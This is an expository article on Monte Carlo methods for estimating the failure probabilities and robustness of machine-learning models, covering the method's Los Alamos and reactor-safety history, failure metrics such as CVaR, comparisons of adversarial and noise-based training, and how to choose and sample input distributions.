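# Monte Carlo Methods for Assessing the Robustness of Machine-Learning Models

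## What Monte Carlo assessment is and where it came from

A Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by drawing random samples and averaging the results. Engineers use such methods to assess the robustness of machine-learning models, meaning how well a model keeps working when its inputs vary, for example when a camera image picks up noise or a sensor reads slightly high. They choose a probability distribution over inputs, draw many inputs from it, run the model on each one, and count the failures. The share of failures estimates how often the model would fail on inputs from that distribution. Engineers can also use the same runs to measure how much the output varies and, with some extra work, to identify which inputs cause the variation.

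Monte Carlo assessment is mostly used for models too complicated for anyone to calculate these quantities exactly. The method is much older than machine learning. Physicists at Los Alamos developed it in the 1940s to track neutrons through nuclear weapons, and safety analysts began using it in the 1970s to study reactor accidents.

### A model as a function with a random input

After training, a model's parameters are fixed, and the model is a function that maps a list of numbers x to an output. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, is a list of 784 numbers. To assess robustness, we treat the input as a random variable X with probability density p(x), called the input distribution. Every result depends on this distribution, so a model that almost never fails under faint noise may fail often in fog.

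The next step is to reduce the model's behaviour on x to a single number, the score function s(x), with the convention that the model fails when s(x) is zero or more. Suppose the image shows a 7. The score could be the model's highest rating for any wrong digit minus its rating for 7, so that it reaches zero when a wrong digit draws level. The failure probability is then

P = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

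where 1[·] equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero when it does not. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs on which the model fails. With some other function h(x) in place of the zero-or-one function, the same integral gives the average of h, such as the model's mean output.

For a linear model with normal noise, this integral is easy. Let s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and let X be a clean input x₀ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. So the score is normal too, with mean s(x₀) and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. An integral over hundreds of coordinates has collapsed into a question about one normal variable, and the answer is

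P = Φ( s(x₀) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below z. If the clean input scores −10, the weights have length 5 and σ is 1, then P = Φ(−2), or about 0.023.

This argument fails for a deep network because the network has non-linear steps between its linear layers. The most common such step replaces every negative number with zero. The network is still linear within any region of inputs where the same numbers turn negative, but there can be many such regions. A network that applies this step to 1,000 numbers has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of which numbers are replaced, though far fewer occur in practice. The set of failing inputs is made up of flat-sided pieces from these regions, and in general there is no formula for the probability of even one piece under a normal distribution in hundreds of dimensions. Very small networks and some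 special ones allow an exact answer, but most networks do not.

Trying every input on a grid is also infeasible. Even with two values per pixel, the 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, so this would take about 10²³⁶ runs of the model.

### The Monte Carlo average

The alternative is to draw N inputs x₁, …, x_N independently from the input distribution and take the share that fail:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[s(xᵢ) ≥ 0].

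On average over repetitions this estimate equals P exactly. Any single attempt will miss by some amount, and the standard error measures how large the miss typically is: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over repetitions of the whole sampling procedure. Let V be the variance of the result of one run. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of N results has variance NV. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves V/N, and so

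standard error = √(V/N).

For a result that is either one or zero, V is P(1 − P). The error falls as 1/√N. Four times as many runs halve it, and one more correct decimal digit costs a hundred times as many. (How to turn a standard error into a confidence interval, a range with a stated reliability, is a separate matter.)

That is slow, but the number of inputs to the model does not appear in the formula, because each run turns all the inputs, whether 784 numbers or 784,000, into a single result. The method then averages N of these results, each with variance V. More inputs may change V and usually increase the computation each run needs, but they do not change how fast the error shrinks as N grows.

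For a smooth function of d inputs, the error of a simple midpoint grid falls as N^(−2/d). With one or two inputs, this is much faster than Monte Carlo's rate of N^(−1/2). The rates are equal at four inputs, and beyond that the grid quickly becomes less efficient. With 784 inputs, halving the grid's error takes 2³⁹² times as many runs, or about 10¹¹⁸. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, the physicist Nicholas Metropolis (1987) accordingly recommended random sampling as an efficient way to evaluate complicated integrals in many dimensions.

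### An example with a known answer

It is hard to judge a sampling method on a problem whose answer nobody knows. So take a deliberately trivial model, the running example from here on. It has two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and it fails when

(x₁ + x₂)/√2 ≥ t.

The sum of the two inputs has variance 2, so dividing it by √2 gives a variance of 1. The left-hand side is therefore a standard normal variable, and the exact failure probability is 1 − Φ(t). On a plane with axes x₁ and x₂, the failing inputs are all the points beyond a straight line at distance t from the origin.

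| Threshold t | Exact failure probability | Roughly one failure in | Expected failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 740 | 13.5 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 294,000 | 0.034 |

At t = 3, ten thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.00037, which is 27% of the true value, so the estimate is rough but usable. At t = 4.5, the same number of runs will contain no failures about 97% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Reaching the same 27% relative error would take about four million runs. That is easy for a model with two inputs and one addition, but it can be very difficult for a large network. A failure rate of a few in a million may well matter in a system that millions of people use.

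### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

When a model's inputs are random, uncertainty analysis finds the resulting distribution of the output, and sensitivity analysis finds how much each input contributes to the output's variation.

In the running example, uncertainty analysis gives a standard normal distribution for (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and sensitivity analysis attributes half of the variance to each input. If the model instead failed when (3x₁ + x₂)/√10 was at least t, that quantity would also have a standard normal distribution, so the failure probabilities and the result of the uncertainty analysis would be the same. The sensitivity analysis would change, with x₁ accounting for 90% of the variance and x₂ for 10%.

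The difference matters to anyone who wants to fix the model. At t = 3, the changed version fails with probability 0.00135. Removing all the noise from x₂, by holding it at zero, lowers that probability to about 0.0008, while removing the noise from x₁ instead lowers it to below 10⁻²⁰. An engineer with the budget for one better sensor would therefore reduce failures far more by using it to measure x₁.

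Reactor safety analysis addresses both questions. In *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988) divide the work into describing the uncertainty of the inputs, propagating it through the model, and identifying which sources of uncertainty matter to the result. They include the last task because it shows where better data would help a decision most. They call all three tasks "uncertainty analysis", so the vocabulary is not uniform across fields.

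### Solitaire and neutrons

Statisticians knew about random sampling long before computers, but mostly avoided it because the calculations took so long by hand. Enrico Fermi did use it, in Rome in the early 1930s, to study how neutrons slow down. He worked with a small mechanical adding machine and published nothing about the method. According to Metropolis, Fermi enjoyed astonishing his colleagues with predictions that seemed too good to believe, and only later admitted that he had calculated them by random sampling on sleepless nights.

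The revival began in 1946, when Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness. In his account, which Roger Eckhardt (1987) reproduces, Ulam wondered how likely he was to win a game of Canfield solitaire. He spent a lot of time on the combinatorics before it occurred to him that he could simply play a hundred games and count the wins. By the rule above, a hundred games would give him the chance of winning with a standard error of at most five percentage points, whatever the rules of the game. He saw at once that fast computers could use the same approach to study the diffusion of neutrons, and he took the idea to John von Neumann.

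On 11 March 1947 von Neumann sent a detailed plan to Robert Richtmyer, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The problem was a sphere of fissionable material inside a shell of other material. For each hundred neutrons at the start, how many would there be a moment later? His answer was to follow neutrons one at a time and let random numbers settle what happened to each:

- The neutron starts with a random position and velocity.
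- A random number u between 0 and 1 sets the distance to its next collision. Taking −ln u, in units of the average distance between collisions, makes short flights more common than long ones in the proportion that physicists observe.
- Another random number picks the kind of collision. The interval from 0 to 1 has one stretch each for scattering, absorption and fission, and the length of each stretch equals the probability of that outcome.
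- A fission releases two, three or four new neutrons, and the calculation follows each of them in turn.

A punched card with 80 entries stored each neutron's state. Von Neumann estimated that tracking 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each would take about five hours on ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Metropolis suggested the name "Monte Carlo", alluding to an uncle of Ulam's who used to borrow money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo".

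ENIAC then moved from Philadelphia to Maryland, and many observers doubted that it would work again. Metropolis (1985) recalled in *Monte Carlo* that it was running by the late spring of 1948. He and von Neumann used it for the first ambitious test of the method, a set of nine neutron problems.

Eckhardt likens each neutron's history to a single game of solitaire, and one run of a neural network on a random input is comparable to both. In all three cases, nobody can write down the overall probability, but averaging the results of repeated trials gives an estimate. The uncertainty of that average falls as √(V/N), where V is the variance of a single trial's result and N is the number of trials.

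The trouble at t = 4.5 is also familiar from neutron physics. Eckhardt notes that in a typical shielding calculation, only one neutron in many thousands gets through the shield. If the true figure were one in 10,000, a calculation with a hundred neutrons would record none getting through 99 times out of 100. In one remedy he describes, the program calculates the small probability at every collision that the neutron will escape from that point, adds it to a running total, and then continues the history as usual. Every neutron then contributes to the estimate, which has the same average but less variance. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris addressed the same problem by splitting a neutron that had made it deep into the shield into several copies.

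### Reactor accidents and the study of 1975

Reactor engineers also had to estimate the probability of a rare event, a core meltdown, that they could not measure by experiment. By the mid-1970s, the United States had about 50 commercial nuclear plants with some 200 reactor-years of combined operation, and no core had melted. That record was too short to distinguish a yearly risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000.

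The obvious alternative, calculating the probability from its parts, had already failed once. *WASH-1400*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Bartel, 2016), describes how the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford site proposed in 1953 to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff struggled to think of every way a reactor could fail, and the failure data did not fit the method. Its statisticians also knew little about reactors, and its engineers knew little about statistics.

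The first full-scale attempt to reach publication was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed it. His team traced how accidents could unfold and drew a fault tree for each safety system involved. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks the failure of a system down into the failures that could cause it. For example, the safety equipment needs both alternating and direct current. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the equipment loses power with a probability very close to 0.002. The tree continues down to human errors and failures of pumps, valves and switches for which data exist.

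The data on failure rates were so poor that the high end of the range for most rates was 10 or 100 times the low end, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that the team treated each rate as a random variable rather than choosing a single best value. They gave each rate a range that they judged 90% likely to contain the true value. They then fitted a log-normal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, by placing 5% of the probability below the range and 5% above it, which is enough to determine the whole curve. For an emergency diesel generator, the probability of failing to start when needed was given a range of 0.01 to 0.1, which puts the median at about 0.03.

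The study then used Monte Carlo sampling, which draws one value for each uncertain quantity from its distribution, combines the values according to the tree, and records the resulting probability. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible answers, from which the study took its medians and 90% limits. It used the method for the failure probabilities of safety systems and again for the probabilities of radioactive releases.

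Adding up the medians would have been simpler, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that it would have given a different answer. In the example of the two power supplies, if each probability of 0.001 is only the median of a log-normal distribution with a 90% range from 0.0001 to 0.01, the median of the sum is about 0.0028, rather than the 0.002 obtained by adding the medians. A log-normal distribution has a long upper tail, so a value far above its median raises the total by much more than a low value could reduce it.

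The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at roughly a factor of five in either direction.

The Reactor Safety Study used random numbers differently from von Neumann. His draws represented physical chance, such as whether a neutron scatters. The study's draws represented partly real differences between plants and partly the analysts' ignorance of the correct rate. Bohn and colleagues insist on keeping variability and ignorance apart, since more knowledge reduces only ignorance. More sampling reduces neither variability nor ignorance; it shrinks the standard error of the calculated median and limits, but not the spread between those limits, which comes from the ranges the analysts put in.

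The results therefore depend on the ranges and the fault trees. The study tested the distributions and found that their exact shape made little difference to them. It also acknowledged that nobody can prove that a complex fault tree includes every significant path to failure, the difficulty that had stopped General Electric.

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which the Commission had appointed to examine the study, supported its general method. The group could not say whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the uncertainties. Its reasons included inadequate data and inconsistent propagation of the uncertainties through the calculation.

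## Defining failure and choosing the number to estimate

For most machine-learning models, the evaluator has to define failure and then choose which number to calculate from the runs. Either choice can change which of two models looks more robust. The Reactor Safety Study could take its definition of failure for granted, because everyone agrees that a melted core is a failure.

### From a requirement to a score

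For a classifier, the requirement "answer correctly" gives the score already used for the image of a 7, the best wrong class's rating minus the right one's. If fⱼ(x) is the rating of class j and y is the right class, then

s(x) = max_{j≠y} fⱼ(x) − f_y(x).

Suppose the model rates a clean image of a 7 at 6.1 for the digit 7 and 4.0 for the closest rival, the digit 1. The score is the rival's rating minus the correct digit's, or −2.1. If noise changes these ratings to 5.2 for the 7 and 5.5 for the 1, the score rises to 0.3 and the model fails. A negative score also shows how close the model came to failing, and some methods for estimating rare failures need that information.

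For a model that predicts a number g(x), the requirement needs a tolerance τ:

s(x) = |g(x) − y| − τ.

With τ = £20,000, a model that values houses fails when it is wrong by £20,000 or more. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. An engineer worried about a car missing pedestrians could test it only on scenes that contain one, and use s(x) = 0.1 − q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model assigns to a pedestrian being there. The model then fails when that probability is 10% or less. The engineer can combine several requirements by using the largest of their scores, which is zero or more exactly when the model breaks at least one of them.

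y is the difficult part of these formulas, because noise may change the right answer as well as the input. Wang, Webb and Rainforth list three conventions in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019). Some researchers compare the model's answer on the noisy input with its answer on the clean one, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect result. Others compare it with the right answer for the clean input. The strictest convention uses the right answer for the noisy input, but noisy inputs are usually unlabelled.

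Wang and colleagues use the clean label, which is reasonable when the noise is too faint to change the right answer. For the house model, the right choice of y depends on what the noise represents. If a surveyor mismeasures the floor area by five square metres, the house is still worth the same, so y should stay fixed. If the test covers slightly larger houses, y should rise with the area, and keeping it fixed would count some correct valuations as errors.

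### Which number to report

Two imaginary models estimate the distance to the car ahead, with a tolerance of 1 metre. In 1,000 runs, model A is wrong by 0.4 m in 980 runs and by 1.2 m in the other 20. Model B is wrong by 0.2 m in 995 runs and by 30 m in the other five.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mean error | 0.42 m | 0.35 m |
| 99% quantile of the error | 1.2 m | 0.2 m |
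| Mean of the worst 1% of errors | 1.2 m | 15.1 m |

Model B is better on the first three rows, but most people would rather sit in a car that uses model A.

The failure probability measures how often the model breaks the requirement, but not by how much. The mean error is the right quantity when losses add up, as financial losses do, but many small errors can give the same mean as a few disastrous ones. The 99% quantile is the level that the error stays at or below in 99% of runs. It works well as a specification ("within 0.2 m, 99% of the time"), but model B's quantile would be the same if its five bad errors were 300 m.

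The mean of the worst few per cent does register those errors. Its usual name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a loss L and a worst share q, it equals

CVaR = min over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / q },

where E is the average over runs. The minimum occurs when a is the quantile. For model B, with q = 0.01 and a = 0.2, the formula gives 0.2 + (0.005 × 29.8)/0.01 = 15.1. Written this way, CVaR can also serve as a training objective, because gradient descent can adjust a and the model's parameters together. The drawback is that only ten of the 1,000 runs determine the estimate, so it is much noisier than the mean. It also does not show how often the model breaks the requirement.

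All four quantities refer to one level of noise, and plotting failure against noise level can lead to a different conclusion about a model. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When random noise could shift each pixel value by up to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with standard training failed 2.4% of the time and one trained to resist attacks failed 0.4% of the time. At 0.12 the rates were 52.9% and 5.2%, so the results at 0.03 gave little indication of how far apart the networks are in heavy noise.

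Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, draw a related curve for the size of the error. They add normal noise to the test inputs and raise its standard deviation σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, in units of each input's own spread. At each step they estimate the level that the network's mean squared error (or a counterpart of it for classifiers) stays below with 95% probability, and divide it by the error without noise. This ratio reached 2 at σ of about 0.15 for a network that reads handwritten digits and at 0.30 for one that diagnoses breast cancer. For one that diagnoses heart disease, it was still just below 2 at σ = 1. The 95% probability is over repetitions of the noise, and the error in each repetition is an average over the whole data set, so the curve can stay low even if the network does very badly on a few inputs.

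Levene and Harris also reduce each curve to a single index, which is riskier. They fit an S-shaped function, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and rank the five networks by how late their curves rise. A toy network that predicts cancer death rates from 31 data points ranks first, even though its error doubles at σ = 0.055, sooner than any other network's, and its fitted curve levels off at about 240 times the error without noise. The rescaling removes this information, so the index compares only the shapes of the curves. The noise level at which a model's curve crosses a chosen limit is a better measure of how much noise the model can tolerate.

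### One input or a population of inputs

Robustness around one clean input x₀ has its own failure probability,

P(x₀) = Pr[ s(x₀ + δ) ≥ 0 ],

where δ is the random noise. Webb and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in 2019, using a change in the model's own answer as the failure. Wang and colleagues extended it to a population by averaging over clean inputs as well, which gives P = E[P(X₀)], with X₀ a clean input drawn at random.

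The average failure probability doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose one model fails on each of 1,000 road signs with probability 0.005, while another never fails on 990 of the signs but fails half the time on the other ten. Both have a population failure probability of 0.5%. If a camera photographs each sign three times, with fresh noise each time, the first model gets all three photographs of a given sign wrong about once in eight million attempts, while the second does so once in eight attempts on any of its ten bad signs. Repeating the measurement is therefore a much weaker safeguard for the second model.

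Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy of each input is often enough to estimate the population average. A few fragile inputs usually dominate the average, and the errors on individual inputs cancel over a large data set. But one copy per sign would give about five failures in 1,000 for both of these models, so telling them apart requires multiple noisy copies of each sign.

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each test image, and their results show this concentration in a real network. With noise of up to 0.03, the network with standard training was right on 97.64% of the copies on average, but only 89.82% of the images were at least 99% robust. Those images can account for at most 0.9 of the 2.36 percentage points of failure. The remaining tenth of the images must supply at least 1.46 points, so the network fails on them at least 14% of the time on average. (The 99% test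 is itself rough with 100 copies: an image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass it about 40% of the time.)

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, define population robustness without labels, by comparing pairs of inputs. They draw x and x′ from the input distribution and require that

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here δ is a fixed distance rather than random noise. When two inputs are within δ of each other, the outputs must differ by no more than k times the distance between the inputs, with an exception rate of at most ε. A model can meet this condition and still be wrong, because the condition tests only stability. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that existing robustness measures often disagree because each captures only part of the property, and that probabilistic ones tend to overestimate robustness.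 It proposes an alternative based on the model's behaviour on the next unseen input.

### Is it enough to be robust to most inputs?

Worst-case robustness requires that no perturbation of a given input within distance δ change the model's answer. Mangal and colleagues think this is too strict for a model that nobody is attacking. Real inputs come from a non-adversarial probability distribution, so a failure on a very improbable input may be acceptable. They add that requiring robustness around every possible input is intractable to check, and that most real networks would fail the requirement anyway. Their paper proposes an algorithm for checking a probabilistic version of robustness but reports no experiments with it.

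Wang and colleagues add that a model's worst-case performance doesn't measure its performance in other cases. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans. Training against attacks might make it robust to every small perturbation on 80% of scans, while random scanner noise often causes errors on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could defeat it on many more scans.

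A set of failing inputs can have almost no probability and still be easy for an attacker to find. The earlier linear model gave its clean input a score of −10 and had a weight vector w of length 5. An attacker who knows w can move the input along it, which raises the score by 5 per unit of distance, so a step of length 2 is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the input has 784 features and we instead add random normal noise with standard deviation 0.25 to each one. The noise typically has length 0.25 × √784 = 7, more than three times the attacker's step. But nearly all of it points in directions that leave the score unchanged, so the failure probability is Φ(−8), or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is too small for any feasible number of random draws to reveal the weakness.

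Real networks behave in much the same way. Wang and colleagues tested a network with standard training on CIFAR-10. It classified 89.4% of images correctly under random noise, but 0.0% when an attack chose the perturbation within the same limit on each pixel.

So the dispute is largely about whether anyone will search for inputs that make the model fail. Mangal and colleagues' argument is persuasive for a camera in a factory. It fails for a spam filter, because spammers try new wording until something gets through. It can also fail without any malice. A program that generates thousands of bridge designs and keeps the one that a model rates strongest is searching for the model's errors, whether or not its owner knows it. In these cases, a failure probability under random noise is the wrong number to rely on, although randomized smoothing does use random noise to obtain guarantees against attacks.

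### Training for each kind of robustness

If training for one kind of robustness also produced the other, the dispute would matter less in practice. *PRBench* tests this with 229 models, covering 13 training methods, seven image data sets and ten network architectures. Zhang and colleagues used four attack methods to measure robustness to attacks, and the 100 noisy copies of each image to measure probabilistic robustness. For the latter, they reported the average share of copies classified correctly and the share of images for which correct classifications exceeded a threshold such as 99%.

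The main comparison is between adversarial training and training on random perturbations. Adversarial training searches for the perturbation of each training image that most increases the network's loss, and trains the network on the result. The simplest random method adds noise to each image, and a more elaborate one minimises the CVaR of the loss under noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents robustness to most perturbations as a middle way between standard training, which is accurate but brittle, and adversarial training, which is robust but overly conservative. A hybrid method runs several attacks on each image and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of failures.

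These are the results for one network architecture on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The attack column gives the strongest attack.

| Training | Right without noise | Right under attack | Stays right, noise up to 0.03 | Stays right, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |
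| Hybrid | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |

Adversarial training gives better robustness to random noise than training on random noise does, and Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held across the benchmark. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness. However, those methods keep more accuracy on clean images, and their robustness carries over better from training images to new ones. Training on simple random noise beats CVaR training here on accuracy and at both noise levels, in about a twentieth of the training time.

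The last two columns count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. Zhang and colleagues exclude the rest because they don't count keeping a wrong answer as robustness. This isolates the effect of noise, but it leaves out the errors the network makes without noise, which also affect users. Multiplying the noise columns by the accuracy without noise gives the approximate share of all images that the network classifies correctly under noise, ignoring wrong answers that noise happens to correct. For noise of up to 0.03, this share is about 93% for random-noise training and 84% for adversarial training, so the ranking reverses. At 0.12, the shares are 66% and 80%, so adversarial training leads again.

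The same difference in counting probably explains much of an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who count every image. They found that training on random noise gave 92.4% accuracy under noise, compared with 88.1% for adversarial training. The suggestion that adversarial training makes the other methods unnecessary therefore seems too strong for a model that will face only faint noise and no attackers.

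### Setting an acceptable failure probability

The International Organization for Standardization defines the robustness of an AI system as the degree to which it maintains its performance. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, note that an earlier standard used "ability" instead of "degree", and that the change requires a measurable level of robustness. Someone still has to choose that level, and a good starting point is the number of times the system will be used.

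A model used N times a day with failure probability P per use fails NP times a day on average. If N is one million and the operator can tolerate an average of one failure a day, P must be at most 10⁻⁶. For one failure a year, P must be at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. In the running example, the threshold t = 3 would give 1,350 failures a day and t = 4.5 would give 3.4. The failure probability at t = 4.5 is therefore too high for the limit of one failure a day, even though it was already hard to estimate with 10,000 runs.

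If failures average one a day, many days will still have several. If failures are independent, the probability of a day without any is (1 − P)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−NP), which is only 37% when NP = 1. Raising it to 99% requires an NP of about 0.01, and so a P of about 10⁻⁸. P can be higher if most failures are harmless. If only one failure in 50 does any harm, a limit of one harmful failure a day allows 50 failures a day, and P can be 5 × 10⁻⁵. The one-in-50 figure then needs its own evidence.

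These limits assume that the uses follow the input distribution, which is not true when attackers search for failures. If a share a of the uses comes from attackers who succeed with probability A, the expected number of failures is N[(1 − a)P + aA]. With P = 10⁻⁶, one attacker in every 100,000 uses and A = 1, the operator gets about 11 failures a day instead of one, and reducing P further would barely help. For cases where the distribution of the perturbations is unknown, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate.

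A limit on the average also allows one user to suffer all the failures. Suppose the million uses are pictures from 10,000 fixed cameras, each taking 100 a day. One failure a day meets the limit of 10⁻⁶ even if it always happens at the same camera, which then fails on 1% of its pictures. The operator can prevent this by setting a second limit for each camera, such as one failure in 10,000 pictures, which allows a camera to fail about once every 100 days.

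## Choosing the distribution of inputs

To check that a model fails at most once in a million uses, an operator has to test it on inputs that resemble those uses. If the test inputs come from the wrong distribution, drawing more of them reduces the random error in the estimated failure rate but does not remove the error caused by the wrong distribution.

### Noise around one input

The simplest choice is to draw uniformly from a ball, the region within a fixed distance of a data point. This requires no knowledge of the sensor, and two laboratories can easily run the same test on different models. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the ball is a cube, and each pixel gets its own uniform random shift.

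When a model has many inputs, most of the points in a ball defined by ordinary straight-line distance lie close to its surface. In 784 dimensions, the ball's volume grows as the 784th power of its radius, so half of the points lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. The test therefore applies almost the same amount of noise every time, and the result depends heavily on the chosen radius.

Real sensors usually make small errors more often than large ones, and the size of the error can depend on the reading. A thermometer, for example, may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones. Some inputs also have limits, such as a percentage that can't go above 100. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, therefore give each input its own noise distribution. For an input that takes one of several categories,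 they use a table of the probabilities that each category changes into each of the others.

One study tested a network that uses ten weather variables to classify whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria is below 10 km. It based the noise on ten slightly different reconstructions of each hour's weather, whose spread shows how uncertain each variable is and how the errors vary together. For many of the hours tested, this noise almost never changed the network's answer, and it did not change the answer more than half the time for any hour. But ten reconstructions can differ from their average in at most nine independent directions, so noise based on them leaves at least one direction untested in the space of the ten input variables.

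*On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes tools for cameras that match each kind of noise to a physical cause: blur for vibration, missing pixels or lines for a failing sensor, and random normal noise for electrical interference. If a model narrowly misses its target, their procedure allows testers to reduce the noise until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find how much noise the model tolerates, but estimating how often it will fail in use requires the noise level of the actual camera.

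### Realistic transformations

A bumpy road can rotate or blur a car camera's whole picture. Rotating an image by a few degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so faint pixel noise will practically never produce a rotated image. The tester can instead transform each image using a function with one or two random parameters, such as the angle of rotation. The parameters must stay within a range that doesn't change the right answer, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

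Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, tested networks on CIFAR-10 photographs this way. An image passed if they could conclude, with 99.99% confidence, that at most 5% of its transformed versions would change the network's answer. These are the shares of 1,000 images that passed:

| Transformation | Range | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | up to 35° either way | 32.0% | 15.4% |
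| Shift in position | up to 30% | 79.4% | 61.7% |
| Change in colour saturation | up to 30% | 96.4% | 80.3% |
| Blur | squared radius up to 9 | 3.4% | 18.8% |

The network with standard training does better on the first three rows and much worse on the last. Which network is more robust depends on how often the camera will blur, rotate or shift its pictures. The distribution within each range matters too. A camera bolted to a wall may occasionally tilt by 2° but hardly ever by 30°, so drawing angles uniformly up to 35° would greatly overrepresent large tilts.

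### Inputs from real use

If the model is already in service, the tester can draw from a log of the inputs it has received. The log contains real noise in its natural proportions and relationships between inputs that nobody thought to model. But it may miss rare situations. A situation that occurs on average once in 10,000 inputs has about a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 10,000. Drawing a million times from that log doesn't help, because it only repeats the same 10,000 inputs. Adding sensor noise to each input fills small gaps between them, but it can't add conditions the log lacks, such as fog when every logged day was sunny.

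A generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data, can combine things that the log shows only separately, such as pedestrians and fog. However, its mistakes affect the estimate. The failure probabilities under the generated and the real inputs can differ by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Even with an excellent generator, at a distance of 0.01, a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶ could be estimated as about 0.01. Generated inputs are therefore better for discovering failures, which people can then inspect, than for estimating how often rare failures occur.

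An operational profile lists the situations a system will meet and how frequently each occurs. If situation k makes up a share πₖ of all uses and the model fails in it with probability Pₖ, then

P = Σ πₖPₖ.

Suppose a pedestrian detector operates in clear weather 90% of the time, in rain 9% and in fog 1%, with failure probabilities of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05 respectively. Its overall failure probability is 0.00068, and fog contributes almost three quarters of that. In a city with 5% fog and 86% clear weather, the overall probability would be about 0.0027, roughly four times as high. An engineer can calculate this without running the model again, as long as fog is equally thick in both places.

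The profile still requires the other choices, because each situation in it needs its own distribution of inputs. Those inputs could be logged pictures with measured noise or, for a language model, paraphrases of a prompt. Any situation missing from the list gets a weight of zero, so the profile can be incomplete in the same way as a fault tree.

### Turning random numbers into inputs

Computers supply uniform random numbers u between 0 and 1, which the tester must convert into draws from the chosen distribution. The inverse transform does this by setting x = F⁻¹(u), where F(x) is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a value at or below x. This works because x is at or below some value a exactly when u is at or below F(a), which happens with probability F(a). Von Neumann's rule for the distance a neutron travels is an example. There F(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, so the inverse is −ln(1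 − u), which can be replaced by −ln u because 1 − u is also uniform.

When F has no convenient inverse, acceptance-rejection sampling may help. To sample from a density p(x), the method uses a density q(x) that is easy to draw from and a constant M such that p(x) ≤ M q(x) everywhere. It draws x from q, keeps it with probability p(x)/(M q(x)), and otherwise tries again. It discards a larger share of the values that q produces too often, so the values it keeps follow p. On average, it keeps one draw in M.

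Rejection sampling draws a uniform point in a disc by drawing uniform points in the square around it and discarding those outside the disc. This keeps 79% of the points. In ten dimensions it keeps only 0.25%, and in 784 dimensions about one in 10⁸⁸⁹. A direct method for a high-dimensional ball draws an independent standard normal value for each of the d coordinates, rescales the resulting vector to length 1, and multiplies it by the radius times u^(1/d), where u is drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

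### Inputs that vary together

Everything so far describes how to draw one input, or several that are independent. For dependent normal inputs, we need a covariance matrix C, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Find a matrix A with AAᵀ = C, draw a list z of independent standard normal values, and set x = μ + Az, where μ is the list of means. The resulting inputs have exactly the covariances in C. For two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.5, this amounts to

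x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.5z₁ + √0.75 z₂.

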